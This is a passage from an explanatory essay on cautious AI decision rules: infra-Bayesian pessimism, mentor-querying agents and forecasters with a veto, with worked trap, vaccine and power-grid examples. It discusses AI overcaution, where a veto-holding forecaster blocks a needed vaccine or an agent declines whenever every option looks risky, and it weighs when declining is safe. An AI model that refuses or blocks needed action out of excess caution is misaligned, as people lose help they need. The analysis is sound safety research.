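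One objection is that this caution depends on which hypotheses the agent admits. In the trap experiment, Aryal and colleagues let the infra-Bayesian agent consider two kinds of world, one with no trap and one with a trap on the better-paying arm. If they had added a third, with the trap on the other arm, the agent would have had to consider it even without evidence for it. At worst, the better-paying arm would then average 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, and the other arm 0.3 − 10 = −9.7. If the agent had to keep to one arm, it would switch to the better-paying one and take the real trap. If it could choose at random, it would pull each arm half the time. The extra hypothesis would therefore have removed most of the agent's protection.

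Cohen and Hutter include every world in a very large class and use the posterior to determine which are plausible. This makes the agent less likely to overlook a danger completely, but the cut-off for plausibility then depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial theories, like the cautionary stories people tell about what could go wrong. A story in which an engineered organism escapes and spreads doesn't need a complete description of the universe, so it should be easier to include. They have no theorem for this version yet.

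The objection shows that caution requires assumptions, but under these rules the assumptions can be less accurate. In the pessimism example, every prior for disaster from 0.001% to 50% led to the same first decision. Designers could be wrong about a danger by a factor of 10,000 and still get a cautious system, as long as they had not left the danger out or included equally frightening alternatives alongside it.

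### When the mentor doesn't know either

An agent that asks a mentor what to do replaces its own prior with the mentor's. If the mentor chooses the good option with probability r, so does an agent that follows the mentor's advice, so a mentor who is guessing adds nothing. Nobody has experience of handing an economy over to machines, whereas surgeons and pilots have dealt with thousands of cases like their next one. If the agent and mentor have learned from the same human records, they may also make the same mistakes.

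Plaut and colleagues reply that any high-stakes use of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications for which no such mentor exists. This standard is sensible for a surgical robot, but harder to follow if a rival is going ahead with the application anyway.

A mentor can keep the agent out of trouble without understanding every act it proposes. Kosoy's advisor only has to avoid traps and sometimes do the right thing. A person who can't tell whether an unprecedented act is safe may still know that declining is safe. Declining is good enough until someone learns more, because it keeps the option open, as the theory of option value recommends.

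Mentors may also be too slow. A system that makes a million decisions a day and asks about 1% of them would ask 10,000 questions a day. At five minutes per question, answering them would take about 104 people working eight hours a day. Other AI systems could answer most of the questions, but their answers would depend on their own priors.

Cohen and colleagues compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, and they hope that by adulthood the child will be able to judge which unknown dangers to avoid. An AI trained this way wouldn't need a mentor for every later question. But the method works only if the dangers the AI faces later resemble those it met in training, and a superintelligence may create dangers that don't.

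### When refusing to act is the disaster

In the exploding slot machine test, a run ended if the forecaster blocked every arm. Few real situations end when every option is rejected. If an autopilot rejects every possible manoeuvre, for example, the plane is still in the air.

Suppose a new pathogen is spreading and a system must decide whether to release a vaccine that would certainly stop it. Releasing the vaccine loses 1,000 if the vaccine is dangerous, and withholding it loses 1,001 if the pathogen is deadly. The system assigns a 50% probability to the vaccine being dangerous and only 0.1% to the pathogen being deadly, so the expected loss is about 500 for releasing the vaccine and about 1 for withholding it. A pessimistic agent that keeps all these possibilities compares only the worst cases, 1,000 and 1,001, and releases the vaccine. An ordinary Bayesian would correctly withhold it,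 even if its probability for the pathogen being deadly were a hundred times too high.

A forecaster with a veto would probably make a different mistake. It would estimate a 50% chance of harm from the vaccine and block the release, even if the pathogen were 99% likely to be deadly, unless its designers had designed it to count the harm from blocking. They could require it to forecast the harm from every option, including doing nothing. But if every option's chance of harm exceeded the limit, it would have to compare those chances, and its choice would depend on the prior again.

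Cohen and Hutter's agent calls a mentor when every policy could turn out worthless. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor show the forecaster which acts are harmless, which would limit its overcaution. Neither approach helps in an emergency that the mentor doesn't understand.

These rules therefore work best when one of the options is familiar and tolerable, such as leaving a power grid as it is for another year. The designers then don't need an accurate prior for the unfamiliar option, because they lose little by declining it even if it was safe. If the grid is about to fail, they do need one, because the cautious choice of leaving it alone could lead to a blackout.
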